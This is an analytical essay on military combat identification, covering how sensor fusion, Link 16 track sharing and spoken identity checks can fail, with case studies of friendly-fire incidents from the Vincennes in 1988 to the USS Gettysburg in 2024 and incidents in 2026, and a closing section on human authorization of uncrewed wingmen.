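A colored symbol doesn't show the pilot the odds that a contact is hostile. Under the loss table used earlier, contacts at 101 to 1 and at 10,000 to 1 both get the label "hostile", although the first is about a hundred times as likely to be a friend. The pilot also can't see which mix of forces and which loss table the software used, so a label that changes because of a new alert state can look like the result of new evidence.

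Adding a percentage would restore the odds but would not help the pilot find a weak source, because double counting inflates the percentage too. The NATO process's conflict alerts don't help either, because they warn the operator when sources contradict each other, and a copied report that agrees with its original triggers no alert.

To find the weak source, a pilot needs to know how much of the result depends on each piece of evidence. The software could calculate this by removing each piece in turn. For the contact in the example, it would get these results:

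| Evidence removed | Odds that the contact is hostile | Chance of a friend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 396 to 1 | 1 in 397 |
| The radar aircraft's report | 39.6 to 1 | 1 in 41 |
| The type reading | 22 to 1 | 1 in 23 |
| The silence | 20 to 1 | 1 in 21 |
| The type reading and the report | 2.2 to 1 | 1 in 3 |

If the report merely repeated the type reading, an error in that reading would make both worthless. Only the last row shows what would be left in that case, while the first four make it seem that no single piece of evidence is essential. A display would therefore have to group evidence by its original source and test each group as a whole.

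It would also need to show the age of each reading, which aircraft made it, and the software's estimate of how likely it is to belong to this contact. None of that would have revealed the ally with old transponders. To recognize that ally, the pilot would have needed to know that friendly forces also fly type X and that some of their aircraft can't answer identification queries.

Pilots can't study a table for every contact. Skaff (2013), an engineer at Lockheed Martin, argued that sensors and data links had already produced a glut of data in the cockpit, which quickly turns into overload. Fusion is meant to relieve it. A compromise would be to show the usual symbol with one extra figure, the odds that remain after removing the most important group of evidence. For this contact, the figure would be 2.2 to 1. (Whether pilots would make good use of it is a question about people, and the arithmetic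 can't settle it.)

Some of the necessary tools exist. SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012) reported that engineers had given F-35 pilots a way to select a single sensor, after concerns that test pilots would have trouble isolating one. Lemons and colleagues describe a rules-of-engagement assistant that lets the pilot program the sensor results and confidence levels required before a declaration. A rule that requires two named kinds of evidence should be harder to satisfy by double counting than one that requires only 99% confidence.

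These tools work best on evidence from the pilot's own aircraft. Link 16 delivers only the final identity, as Bodenmüller notes, so the fighter's software can't determine whether the radar aircraft's "hostile" identification belongs in the same group as the wingman's reading of the target's type.

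## Using tracks and identities sent by others

Much of what a fighter pilot sees on the display comes from other units' sensors. Links such as Link 16 distribute information that those units have already processed from radar, IFF, electronic receivers, visual sightings and friendly aircraft's reports about themselves, according to Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*. Before a relayed contact reaches the pilot, another unit's computer has grouped measurements into one object, and someone has given it a label. The network's rules then determine which unit's version the pilot gets.

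### How Link 16 shares tracks

Link 16 has no central station. Its terminals transmit in turn on a schedule that planners write in advance, which divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000). If one unit drops out, the others keep communicating. This makes the network hard to disable, but it also means a ship can lose its own connection while everyone else sees a normal picture.

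Friendly units on the network broadcast their own position and identity in precise participant location and identification (PPLI) messages. A PPLI message is strong evidence because it comes from the aircraft's own terminal. But it gets through only if both terminals work, both hold the right encryption keys, and nothing blocks the line between them. IFF has much the same weaknesses. A mountain between a ship and a friendly jet can block both the jet's IFF reply and its PPLI message, unless another unit relays the message. Because both signals can be lost for the same reason, the absence of both is weaker evidence that a contact is hostile than it may seem.

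Enemy aircraft, airliners and friendly aircraft without a terminal appear on the network only if another unit detects and reports them. Ships and radar aircraft do most of this. If several of them reported the same aircraft, it would appear several times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014) describes software rules that prevent this by matching tracks and choosing one unit to report each object. This is normally the unit with the highest track quality, a score for how accurately it is tracking the object's position.

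That score doesn't cover identity. Suppose a radar aircraft has interrogated a contact and labeled it friendly, and a ship with a better radar then takes over the reporting. The friendly label normally stays on the track, but the ship's crew may not know what it was based on.

### Track numbers and conflicting labels

The first unit to report an object gives it a track number from a block reserved for that unit. Link 16 track numbers have five characters, which allows about 524,000 of them, compared with about 4,000 in the older Link 11. Crews use the number to refer to the object on the radio and in orders. But the number is attached to a computer's estimate rather than to the aircraft itself, so an aircraft may get a new number if the radar loses it and finds it again.

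An operator assigns a track's identity label, or software assigns it by applying the identification criteria. If a second unit has a different label for the same track, its software can usually replace "unknown" with something more specific. If one label is "friend" and the other is "hostile", the software alerts the operators, who have to settle the conflict between them. The cell that manages a joint force's data links is normally at the air operations center or the task force's headquarters. It typically includes a joint track data coordinator, who finds such conflicts and helps resolve them. Some conflicts come from operators' mistakes, and others from systems that implement the message standard differently.

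All of this depends on the software matching both labels to one object. If the same aircraft appears as two tracks, one that a unit has labeled friend and one that another unit has labeled hostile, the software treats them as two objects and detects no conflict.

A wrong label can directly control what a weapon does. In a missile-defense test in June 2017, a sailor managing the data link mistakenly labeled the target friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself in flight, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. That mistake only ruined a test, but it would be much more dangerous for a weapon to act on a label that wrongly marks a friendly aircraft as hostile.

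### Cooperative Engagement Capability

The US Navy has a second network for air defense, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). Ships and radar aircraft on it send each other their radar measurements, and each one's computer runs the same program on the combined set. They should all then compute the same track, accurate enough for a ship to fire at a target its own radar can't see.

Because each unit receives detailed measurements quickly, CEC should produce fewer duplicate tracks than Link 16 and be better at telling neighboring aircraft apart. But the units' matching pictures aren't independent evidence. If the shared program attaches an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft, every participant may show the same mistake, and treating their agreement as confirmation would again count the same evidence more than once.

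A ship that uses both networks also has to match their tracks to each other and to its own IFF replies, and an identity can be lost in this extra step.

### How far behind is a track?

A position report describes where an aircraft was. If the report is 12 seconds old and the aircraft flies at 300 meters per second, the aircraft is 3.6 kilometers past the reported point. Link 16's schedule repeats every 12 seconds, so data from a unit that reports once per cycle can get that old before the next report arrives. If one report is lost, the wait doubles to 24 seconds and the gap grows to 7.2 kilometers.

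Software corrects most of this by moving the symbol forward at the last known speed and heading. The prediction is accurate while the aircraft flies straight. If the aircraft turns, the error after *t* seconds is roughly ½*at*², where *a* is its sideways acceleration. An acceleration of 15 meters per second squared, a moderate turn for a fighter, puts the aircraft about 270 meters from its predicted position after six seconds and about 1.1 kilometers after 12 seconds.

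In the earlier example of matching measurements to tracks, the software accepted a gap of up to about 420 meters. The six-second error is within that limit, but the 12-second error exceeds it, so the software would probably treat the turning aircraft as a new object and start a second track. A pilot might then see a friendly symbol still moving along the old heading and an unidentified contact turning away from it.

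### Duplicates, swaps and labels that outlast their evidence

Misaligned sensors also produce duplicate tracks. The position error grows with distance, so a radar that is one degree off misplaces an aircraft 200 kilometers away by about 3.5 kilometers. An error in a radar aircraft's own reported position shifts all its contacts by the same amount. If a friendly jet broadcasts a correct PPLI message, the network may show the jet in the right place and also show the misplaced radar track as an unknown aircraft a few kilometers away. A crew expecting an attack could mistake the duplicate for an enemy following the jet home.

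When two aircraft pass close together, the software can continue each track with the other's measurements, which swaps their numbers and labels. Unlike a duplicate track, a swap doesn't add a symbol that someone might question. If each close pass has a 2% chance of moving a label to the wrong aircraft, the chance of this happening at least once in ten passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

A label can also be much older than the position shown with it. The network updates a track's position every few seconds, so the symbol looks current even if its label comes from a single IFF reply twenty minutes earlier. That reply is still good evidence only if the track has since stayed unbroken and well clear of other aircraft. A pilot can't tell this from the symbol, and a receiving computer can't either unless it also receives the track's history.

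### The night the Gettysburg fired

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was the air-defense commander for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which were fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea. Late on December 21 UTC (December 22 local time), it fired missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier, destroying one and nearly hitting the other.

The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation on December 4, 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes too little joint training, weak cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people didn't speak up firmly enough when something was wrong. The summary doesn't mention equipment, but according to the longer findings that journalists quoted, the ship's means of recognizing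 friends had been failing for weeks.

The Gettysburg had been with the carrier for only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew also took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team didn't understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Following the planned route home is some evidence that a jet is friendly, but a crew can use that evidence only if it knows the route.

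Link 16 was unreliable too. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found its performance on the ship "noticeably degraded" in the weeks and hours before the shooting. That evening it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Universal Time, according to Air Force Times. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, but the investigators also listed a fault with the PPLI messages among the ship's deficiencies. Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the Gettysburg's core interoperability system, which affected identification, track reporting and other functions.

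The IFF system had several intermittent faults. Watchstanders told the investigators that it sometimes showed stale replies, failed to show Mode 5 replies, failed to match replies to CEC tracks, or produced tracks that spiraled. Some of these faults remove a friend's reply, while others leave an old reply on the screen or put a reply in the wrong place. They would have been much harder for an operator to notice than a complete failure.

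The ship's combat information center changed shifts while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators didn't know IFF was malfunctioning. A fault like this makes a missing reply weaker evidence that a contact is hostile. In the invented battle with 900 friends and 100 enemies, a silent contact had a 69% chance of being hostile when 5% of friends failed to reply. If the ship's own faults hid the replies of half the friends, 450 friends and 99 enemies would seem silent, and the chance would drop to 18%. A crew that believed its IFF was working would still think a silent contact was probably hostile.

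Other sensors were also limited at about this time. The crew had to reduce the coverage of the cruiser's main air-search radar until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the ship. The E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead had a radar malfunction.

The Houthis had answered the American strikes earlier than the carrier strike group expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders had switched some strike jets to air defense, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors. As the jets returned, people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown," and the watch team mistook them for cruise missiles.

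The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The pilot of the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, saw the launch and thought the target was a drone. Then one missile changed course toward him. He and his weapon systems officer ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled both from the water.

At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks," the symbols for friendly aircraft, where the ship had reported a cruise missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reported that the battle watch captain, who could stop an engagement on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

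An order would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the second launch, so the full five minutes overstates how long anyone had to save the second crew. But nobody on the staff could have known that the ship would stop at two missiles, and no order came for almost five minutes after the correct identity reached them.

### A retired captain's account

Kevin Eyer, who commanded three Aegis cruisers before he retired, gave a more detailed technical account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, months before the Navy released its findings, and relied on what informed people had told him, so it is weaker evidence than the Navy's investigation.

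According to Eyer, at least one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter and lost the track. When the radar found the aircraft again, someone labeled it an incoming missile. If this is right, the crew had the best possible evidence that the jet was friendly, but lost it with the track because the computer treated the same aircraft as a new contact.

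A second operator reportedly recognized the jet from its radar emissions and sent a report by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer says faults in one program were delaying or losing messages that carried Mode 5 replies, PPLI reports and electronic-warfare identifications. Each of these can help recognize a friend, but all three reached the captain through the same program, so a fault there could block them all. If each instead failed independently one time in twenty, all three would fail together only once in 8,000 times.

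The official findings support parts of this account. They confirm faults in IFF and PPLI, and according to them the operators should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. Eyer also reported that the jet wasn't transmitting on Link 16 when the ship fired. That may be true, or the ship may have failed to process the jet's messages, which would have looked the same on the cruiser's screens.

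Eyer is least convincing when he says that a working CEC would have removed the chance of a mistake. The watchstanders had described IFF replies failing to match CEC tracks, so a working CEC might still have shown an accurate track without the jet's identity. Eyer also says CEC was down that night. The investigators' list of deficient systems includes one that TWZ printed as "CDEC," which may mean CEC.

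### Why the second missile missed

The second crew saw the first jet explode, then saw a missile turn toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, shaking their jet.

The published accounts largely agree on this distance. The Aviationist gives 100 feet, which is less than twice the length of a Super Hornet (about 60 feet). Business Insider's "just a few feet" seems too low. Air Force Times and Business Insider say the missile then exploded in the water.

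The reports disagree on why the missile missed. The Washington Times says it "deactivated before impact", which could mean someone on the ship disabled it or it shut down by itself. In December 2024, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. The crew's account, as reported by TWZ and Air Force Times, mentions the acceleration and the motor burning out but no action by the ship.

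The burnout is a poor explanation by itself, because missiles of this type normally coast for much of their flight and can keep steering after the motor stops. The jet may have accelerated out of reach, the ship may have stopped guiding the missile, or both. The findings quoted in public don't establish which. If someone on the Gettysburg disabled the missile, at least one person corrected the identity in time to save two lives. Otherwise, the crew survived through their own flying and some luck, and no identification check worked.

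### The verdict and the repairs

The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) and elsewhere. (TWZ prints "responsible" in place of "reasonable".) They concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

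Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Adm. George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the group's total risk, given the state of its equipment and training.

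The verdict seems fair to the group as a whole but is harder to apply to the captain alone, because information "available" on a ship can be on a screen he isn't watching or remembered by an operator who has just gone off duty. Breaking Defense reported that the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They could hardly have allowed for a fault nobody had told them about, though the investigators also thought the captain could have understood and reduced the problems beforehand.

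Accounts differ on whether the captain lost his job over the incident. Air Force Times says he "was relieved" in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. Both can be true, because the Navy also uses "relieved" for an ordinary handover. Eyer says nobody fired him for cause. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action against everyone involved, from withdrawing watch qualifications to proceedings under military law. The official declined to publish the results.

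The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system and begun 15 training initiatives. Navy officers told TWZ that the IFF interoperability fault affected other ships too, and described repairs as still under way in December 2025. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to reconcile with these accounts, or with its own description of the malfunctions, unless it means that no part physically broke.

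### An authorization attaches to a track

A captain ordering a shot at an aircraft beyond the horizon has to specify the target by its track, and the weapon system fires at whatever that track currently represents.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, after an apparent mix-up over track numbers shared between ships. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and when the computers combined the two tracks, the Vincennes adopted the frigate's number. The number 4474 then went to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. The airliner was climbing, but in a widely accepted reconstruction, the captain asked what 4474 was doing and was told that it was descending, as an attacker might.

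IFF caused a separate confusion. The airliner was answering with a civil code, but an operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had probably left the interrogator set to the distance of the airliner's departure airfield, which military aircraft also used, and so picked up another aircraft's reply. In both cases, the crew applied information to the airliner that may have been correct for a different aircraft. The Navy's inquiry put much of the blame on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which may explain why nobody caught the mismatches.

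Link 16 has far more track numbers than the Vincennes had, so accidental reuse should now be much rarer. An uncrewed wingman creates a similar problem, because two computers have to identify the same object as the pilot's target. When the pilot selects a hostile track from the network and authorizes the wingman to attack it, the wingman has to match that track to a contact on its own radar. If the network's report is 12 seconds old and the radar shows two aircraft near the predicted position, the software may match the track to the wrong one and send the missile at an aircraft the pilot did not authorize it to attack.

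The same error can occur between permission and launch. Software could sensibly cancel the authorization if a track breaks, merges with another or changes its number after the pilot says yes. That rule would not cover a swap, because both tracks keep their numbers and labels. To catch a swap, a sensor has to measure the aircraft's identity again just before launch, and the software has to compare the result with the evidence for the original label.

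## Checking the identity with controllers and other crews

A pilot can also ask someone else what a target is, usually by voice to a controller in a radar aircraft, on a ship or on the ground. The controller may have a different radar, a separate IFF interrogator and a schedule of the day's friendly flights, and so can provide independent evidence that the pilot's own sensors could not.

### How the spoken check works

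Details differ between air forces, but an American exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The fighter crew reports a contact's altitude and its bearing and distance from a reference point that everyone knows from the briefing.
2. The controller looks for a contact at that position on a separate display.
3. The crew says "declare," the brevity word that asks for an identity.
4. The controller replies with a declaration such as "friendly," "bogey," "bandit" or "hostile," or says that no identification is possible.
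5. The crew compares the reply with its own evidence and with the rules of engagement. If it attacks, it announces the target over the radio, which gives everyone else on the frequency a chance to object.

The second step can go wrong in much the same way as matching an IFF reply to a track. Rounding the bearing to the nearest degree shifts the reported position, and the contact keeps moving while the crew and the controller talk. As a result, the controller may correctly identify a neighboring aircraft instead of the contact.

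The value of a reply also depends on where the controller got the identification. A reply adds a lot if the controller interrogated the contact from another angle or watched it take off. It sounds identical over the radio when the controller is only reading the label off the same Link 16 track that the pilot is looking at, and in that case it adds nothing.

"Bogey" is a useful reply because the pilot then knows that someone looked and could not identify the contact. If nobody replies, the pilot doesn't know whether the controller heard the question, looked, or is still working on it. Likewise, a controller who hears nothing more from a fighter doesn't know whether its crew is waiting or about to shoot.

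### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

The spoken check failed on April 14, 1994, when two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The General Accounting Office's (GAO) *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviewed the military's investigations of the shootdown for Congress. GAO interviewed more than 160 people, but the Pentagon kept it from questioning the officers who had decided on charges.

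The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone in northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. The Black Hawks were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser from Zakhu to Irbil. The two F-15s were supposed to search the zone by radar before any other aircraft entered. The day's flight schedule listed "as required" instead of specific times for the helicopters, and neither fighter pilot knew they were already in the zone.

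An AWACS radar aircraft in Turkish airspace was controlling the flights. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks had left Zakhu and were heading east into the zone. When the F-15 pilots found slow-moving radar contacts and could not identify them electronically, they reported the contacts to the AWACS twice, but nobody told the pilots about the Black Hawks.

According to published accounts of the radio traffic, the controller answered the first report with "clean there," meaning that the AWACS had no radar contact at that position, and the second with "hits there," meaning that it had one. The second answer, unlike "paint," did not indicate whose aircraft it was.

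According to the Air Force's accident board, the AWACS began receiving intermittent friendly IFF replies from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown. The replies became more frequent for three minutes and were then continuous for two. During the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the AWACS screens for the crew to identify the helicopters. Checking with the AWACS was therefore most useful in the minutes before the pilots descended to look.

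Each pilot made one pass. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three to four seconds, and the second pilot looked from farther away for two to three. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted where a Hind, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons. The lead pilot decided they were Hinds and asked the second pilot to confirm. The second pilot answered "Tally two." The lead pilot shot down one helicopter and directed the second pilot to shoot down the other, which he did. All 26 people aboard the two helicopters died.

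The lead pilot later told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters had not acted hostile. He had assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he acknowledged that Syria and Iran also flew Hinds. Even if he had been right about the type, he would have had little evidence of whose they were. The accident board filmed an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk in various ways and concluded that the pilots probably could not have seen the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances they flew.

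### The dispute over the missing replies

The president of the accident board blamed the missing Mode 1 reply on a wrong code. Aircraft in the operation used one Mode 1 code inside the no-fly zone and another outside it. The Black Hawks were still using the outside code, while the F-15s were set to check for the inside one. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely kept the outside code inside the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

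An Air Force task force later concluded instead that the wrong code should not have prevented a reply from appearing, and GAO agreed. The lead pilot had testified to four interrogation attempts. With the settings he described for two of them, his equipment should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code. He made one of those two attempts when he was closer to the helicopters and the AWACS was receiving their replies more and more often.

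The task force is more convincing than the board's president, provided the pilot remembered his settings correctly. A wrong Mode 1 code also can't explain why he saw no Mode 2 reply, since the helicopters were transmitting the correct code in that mode. (The official procedure relied mainly on Modes 2 and 4, but the lead pilot had briefed Modes 1 and 4.)

Nobody has explained why the pilots apparently received no encrypted Mode 4 reply from the helicopters, and the lead pilot may have received one. On the day of the shootdown, he said his first interrogation had produced a positive Mode 4 result. Nine days later he testified that the result had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an equipment anomaly. Tests found no fault in his interrogator. The second pilot's interrogator could not display Mode 4 signals from a test set, but a later laboratory inspection found nothing that would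 have affected its performance. One helicopter's transponder was destroyed. The other had been switched on, but investigators could not establish whether it was fully working.

If that brief reply was real, it was the best evidence either pilot had that the contact was friendly. The pilots told the AWACS that their attempts to get a friendly reply were unsuccessful, so the controllers apparently never learned of it. If they had heard that a contact gave a friendly reply for one second, someone might have mentioned the Black Hawks.

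### How silence became confirmation

At several points, one person could have taken another's silence as evidence that the attack was sound:

| Who kept silent | What they didn't say | What someone else could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The AWACS controllers | That friendly helicopters were in the area | The pilots: no friends are there |
| The senior officer on the AWACS | "Stop" | The pilots: the command has no objection |
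| The second pilot | That he had not identified the helicopters | The lead pilot: we both recognized Hinds |
| The F-15 pilots | That they were about to attack | The senior officer: there is still time |
| The Black Hawk crews | Anything at all | The pilots: nobody down there is on our side |

The Black Hawk crews could not have objected, because they were on a different radio frequency and never heard the fighters. On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft traveling to and from the zone and another handled those inside it, so each may have expected the other to mention the helicopters.

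The senior officer on the AWACS, called the Airborne Command Element, represented the air commander and could stop an attack. Standing orders required crews to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to him, to give headquarters time to check. The F-15 pilots did not report theirs. The accident board thought this unimportant because the officer had been listening anyway. He testified that he had been worrying about an Iraqi trap and had not expected the pilots to shoot so soon after their visual check.

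GAO considered the missing report significant but wrote that it was hard to predict whether the report would have changed the outcome. The board's reasoning seems weak to me as an account of how people respond on a radio, because an officer has to answer a direct report but can wait to see what happens after overhearing a conversation.

Accounts also differ about the second pilot's answer, "Tally two." In radio brevity code, "tally" means that the speaker has sighted a target, and doesn't by itself identify it. The accident board thought the lead pilot had reasonably taken the answer to mean that his partner had also recognized two Hinds. The second pilot said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. An Air Force judge who examined the charges against the second pilot concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before hearing the answer, and so had relieved his partner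 of the duty to identify the helicopters independently.

The lead pilot misunderstood an ambiguous answer in the board's account, and had already decided in the judge's. In both accounts, the second pilot's look added no evidence to the decision. The second pilot told GAO, "We should have taken another pass." Rank doesn't explain why he didn't object, because he was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron and the lead pilot was a captain.

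### What a missing objection is worth

If a controller objects to a fraction *q* of attacks on friendly aircraft and never objects to an attack on an enemy, hearing no objection multiplies the odds that the target is hostile by 1/(1 − *q*). This factor is 10 for a controller who catches nine mistakes in ten, but only 1.25 for one who catches one in five.

In the invented battle, a contact that didn't answer IFF had odds of 2.2 to 1 of being hostile. If the controller then raises no objection, the pilot can't tell from that silence how often the controller catches mistakes. A pilot who assumes that the controller catches nine in ten will raise the odds to 22 to 1, or about one chance in 23 that the target is a friend. If the controller really catches one in five, the odds are only 2.75 to 1, and the target has more than one chance in four of being a friend.

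Adding listeners helps less if each of them feels less responsible for catching mistakes. For example, one person with a clear duty to check who catches 80% of mistakes does slightly better than four people who each independently catch 30%, because the four together catch 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The four catch even fewer if each is reassured by the others' silence.

The obvious remedy is to require an explicit answer and to hold fire without one. But if a full exchange takes 15 seconds, one frequency can carry only four a minute, which would be far too few in a large air battle. The fighters over northern Iraq, though, had plenty of time. The mission director told GAO that they could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refueled and returned before the helicopters left the no-fly zone.

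The operation's commander suspected that rivalry had made the F-15 pilots hurry. F-16s had made the operation's only previous fighter kill, and two more F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the Airborne Command Element to break off an intercept. The director of operations then told their detachment that his word was final.

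Before the shootdown, the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. That record is weak evidence of how well the spoken check worked, because crews had hardly ever been in a position to shoot.

### Charges and repairs

The Air Force investigated 14 officers. It charged the Airborne Command Element and four members of the AWACS crew with dereliction of duty. A court-martial acquitted one of them, the senior director, and the other four received letters of reprimand. The Air Force also charged the second F-15 pilot with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, but dropped the charges. Both pilots received letters of reprimand.

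In August 1995, shortly after a congressional hearing, the Air Force chief of staff disqualified both pilots from aviation service for three years. He also barred three AWACS crew members from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

Commanders began changing the procedures within a day. They put the Black Hawks' flight times on the daily schedule, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades. Every aircraft also had to get spoken confirmation of a working Mode 4 reply before entering the zone. The radios may have helped the spoken check most, because the helicopter crews, who had the strongest reason to object, could now hear what was happening.

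### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Much less is public about two friendly-fire incidents in the 2026 war with Iran. In the first, on March 2 local time, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

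Press reports have attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. CENTCOM's statement doesn't mention one, though "air defenses" could include a fighter as well as a missile battery. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press report from December, still used the official wording. No published finding seems to have settled the question.

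Which of these accounts is right matters for the spoken check. CENTCOM puts the losses at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time, which was just after 7 a.m. and daylight in Kuwait. A fighter pilot close enough to see the F-15Es might have recognized them, while a pilot or battery crew firing from farther away would have depended on sensors and other people. A single fighter would also have had to attack three times, giving someone a chance to object after the first missile. But CENTCOM gives only one time for all three losses, which suggests that chance was short.

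The public statements leave out the range, the weapon and the identity shown on the shooter's display. They also don't say whether anyone asked for a declaration, or whether a Kuwaiti controller could speak directly to an American one. Two countries' forces were defending the same airspace, so a warning might have had to pass through several people before it reached the shooter.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

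The second incident, the loss of a US F-16 on December 4, led to several conflicting explanations within two days. CENTCOM first said only that the pilot had ejected near the coast of Oman and that the cause was under investigation. President Trump said the jet might have been hit or had a mechanical problem (Bickerton, 2026, *US F-16 crashes near Iran*).

Iran also changed its account. The semi-official Mehr news agency reported that an Iranian surface-to-air missile had brought down the jet, then withdrew the report. Iran's military headquarters said another American F-16 had shot it down by mistake. The headquarters cited data from its air defenses but published no evidence, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What brought down the US F-16 over Hormuz* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

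On December 6, CENTCOM announced its preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. It said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and American forces (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The finding supports Iran's claim of friendly fire, but not its claim that the other aircraft was an F-16, since CENTCOM didn't name the type.

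"Incorrect targeting" is a new name for friendly fire. Toropin reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman said on the same day that the department would use the phrase for any "engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". We therefore can't tell from the phrase whether someone misidentified the F-16 or aimed at it by accident.

An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet. Slayton noted that it was unclear whether anything had hit it directly. The most specific theory comes from a New York Times report, summarized in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026). The report suggested that the pilot of a second F-16 might have been targeting an Iranian cruise missile without realizing that the radar had locked onto the other F-16. DeCamp wrote before CENTCOM announced its finding, and this remains a theory.

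If the theory is right, an ordinary declaration might not have helped, because the pilot could have asked about the cruise missile, received a correct "hostile," and then locked onto something else. A useful check would have had to come after the lock and describe the object the radar was then following. If the pilot instead mistook the F-16 for a missile from the start, a controller who knew where the friendly fighters were might have caught the mistake. CENTCOM has not said which happened, what weapon the aircraft used, how far apart the two aircraft were, or whether a controller took part.

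### When the shooter has no second pilot

When the wingman is uncrewed, there is no second pilot to look at the target. A second wingman running the same software can't fully replace that check. Another person could examine the wingman's images, and their opinion would be more independent if they hadn't first heard the software's identification. In 1994, the second pilot had already heard "Hind" when the lead pilot asked him to confirm it.

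The wingman could get a better look than the F-15 pilots did. The lead pilot told GAO that he stayed high as long as possible because he worried about ground fire, hitting the ground and a possible threat from the air. Those dangers matter less with nobody aboard. But if the target is far away, getting a closer look takes time and may bring the wingman within range of an enemy missile.

The controller can still declare the target's identity in the usual way if the authorizing pilot asks for it. But in the Australian test, the operator who authorized the Ghost Bat's shot was aboard the radar aircraft, whose crew a fighter pilot would normally ask for a second opinion. Combining the two jobs saves a radio call but removes a check. An operator in that position would need to ask someone else with separate evidence, such as a ground station or another fighter's crew.

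Other crews may also lose the chance to overhear a mistake. When a fighter pilot announces an attack by voice, everyone on the frequency can object. But an uncrewed wingman's request to fire may travel over a data link and appear only on the authorizing pilot's screen. To keep this check, the pilot could announce the target's position over the radio before authorizing the shot. A friendly crew at that position could then object if it was on the same frequency. If the target were another uncrewed wingman, its distant controller would have to notice and object.

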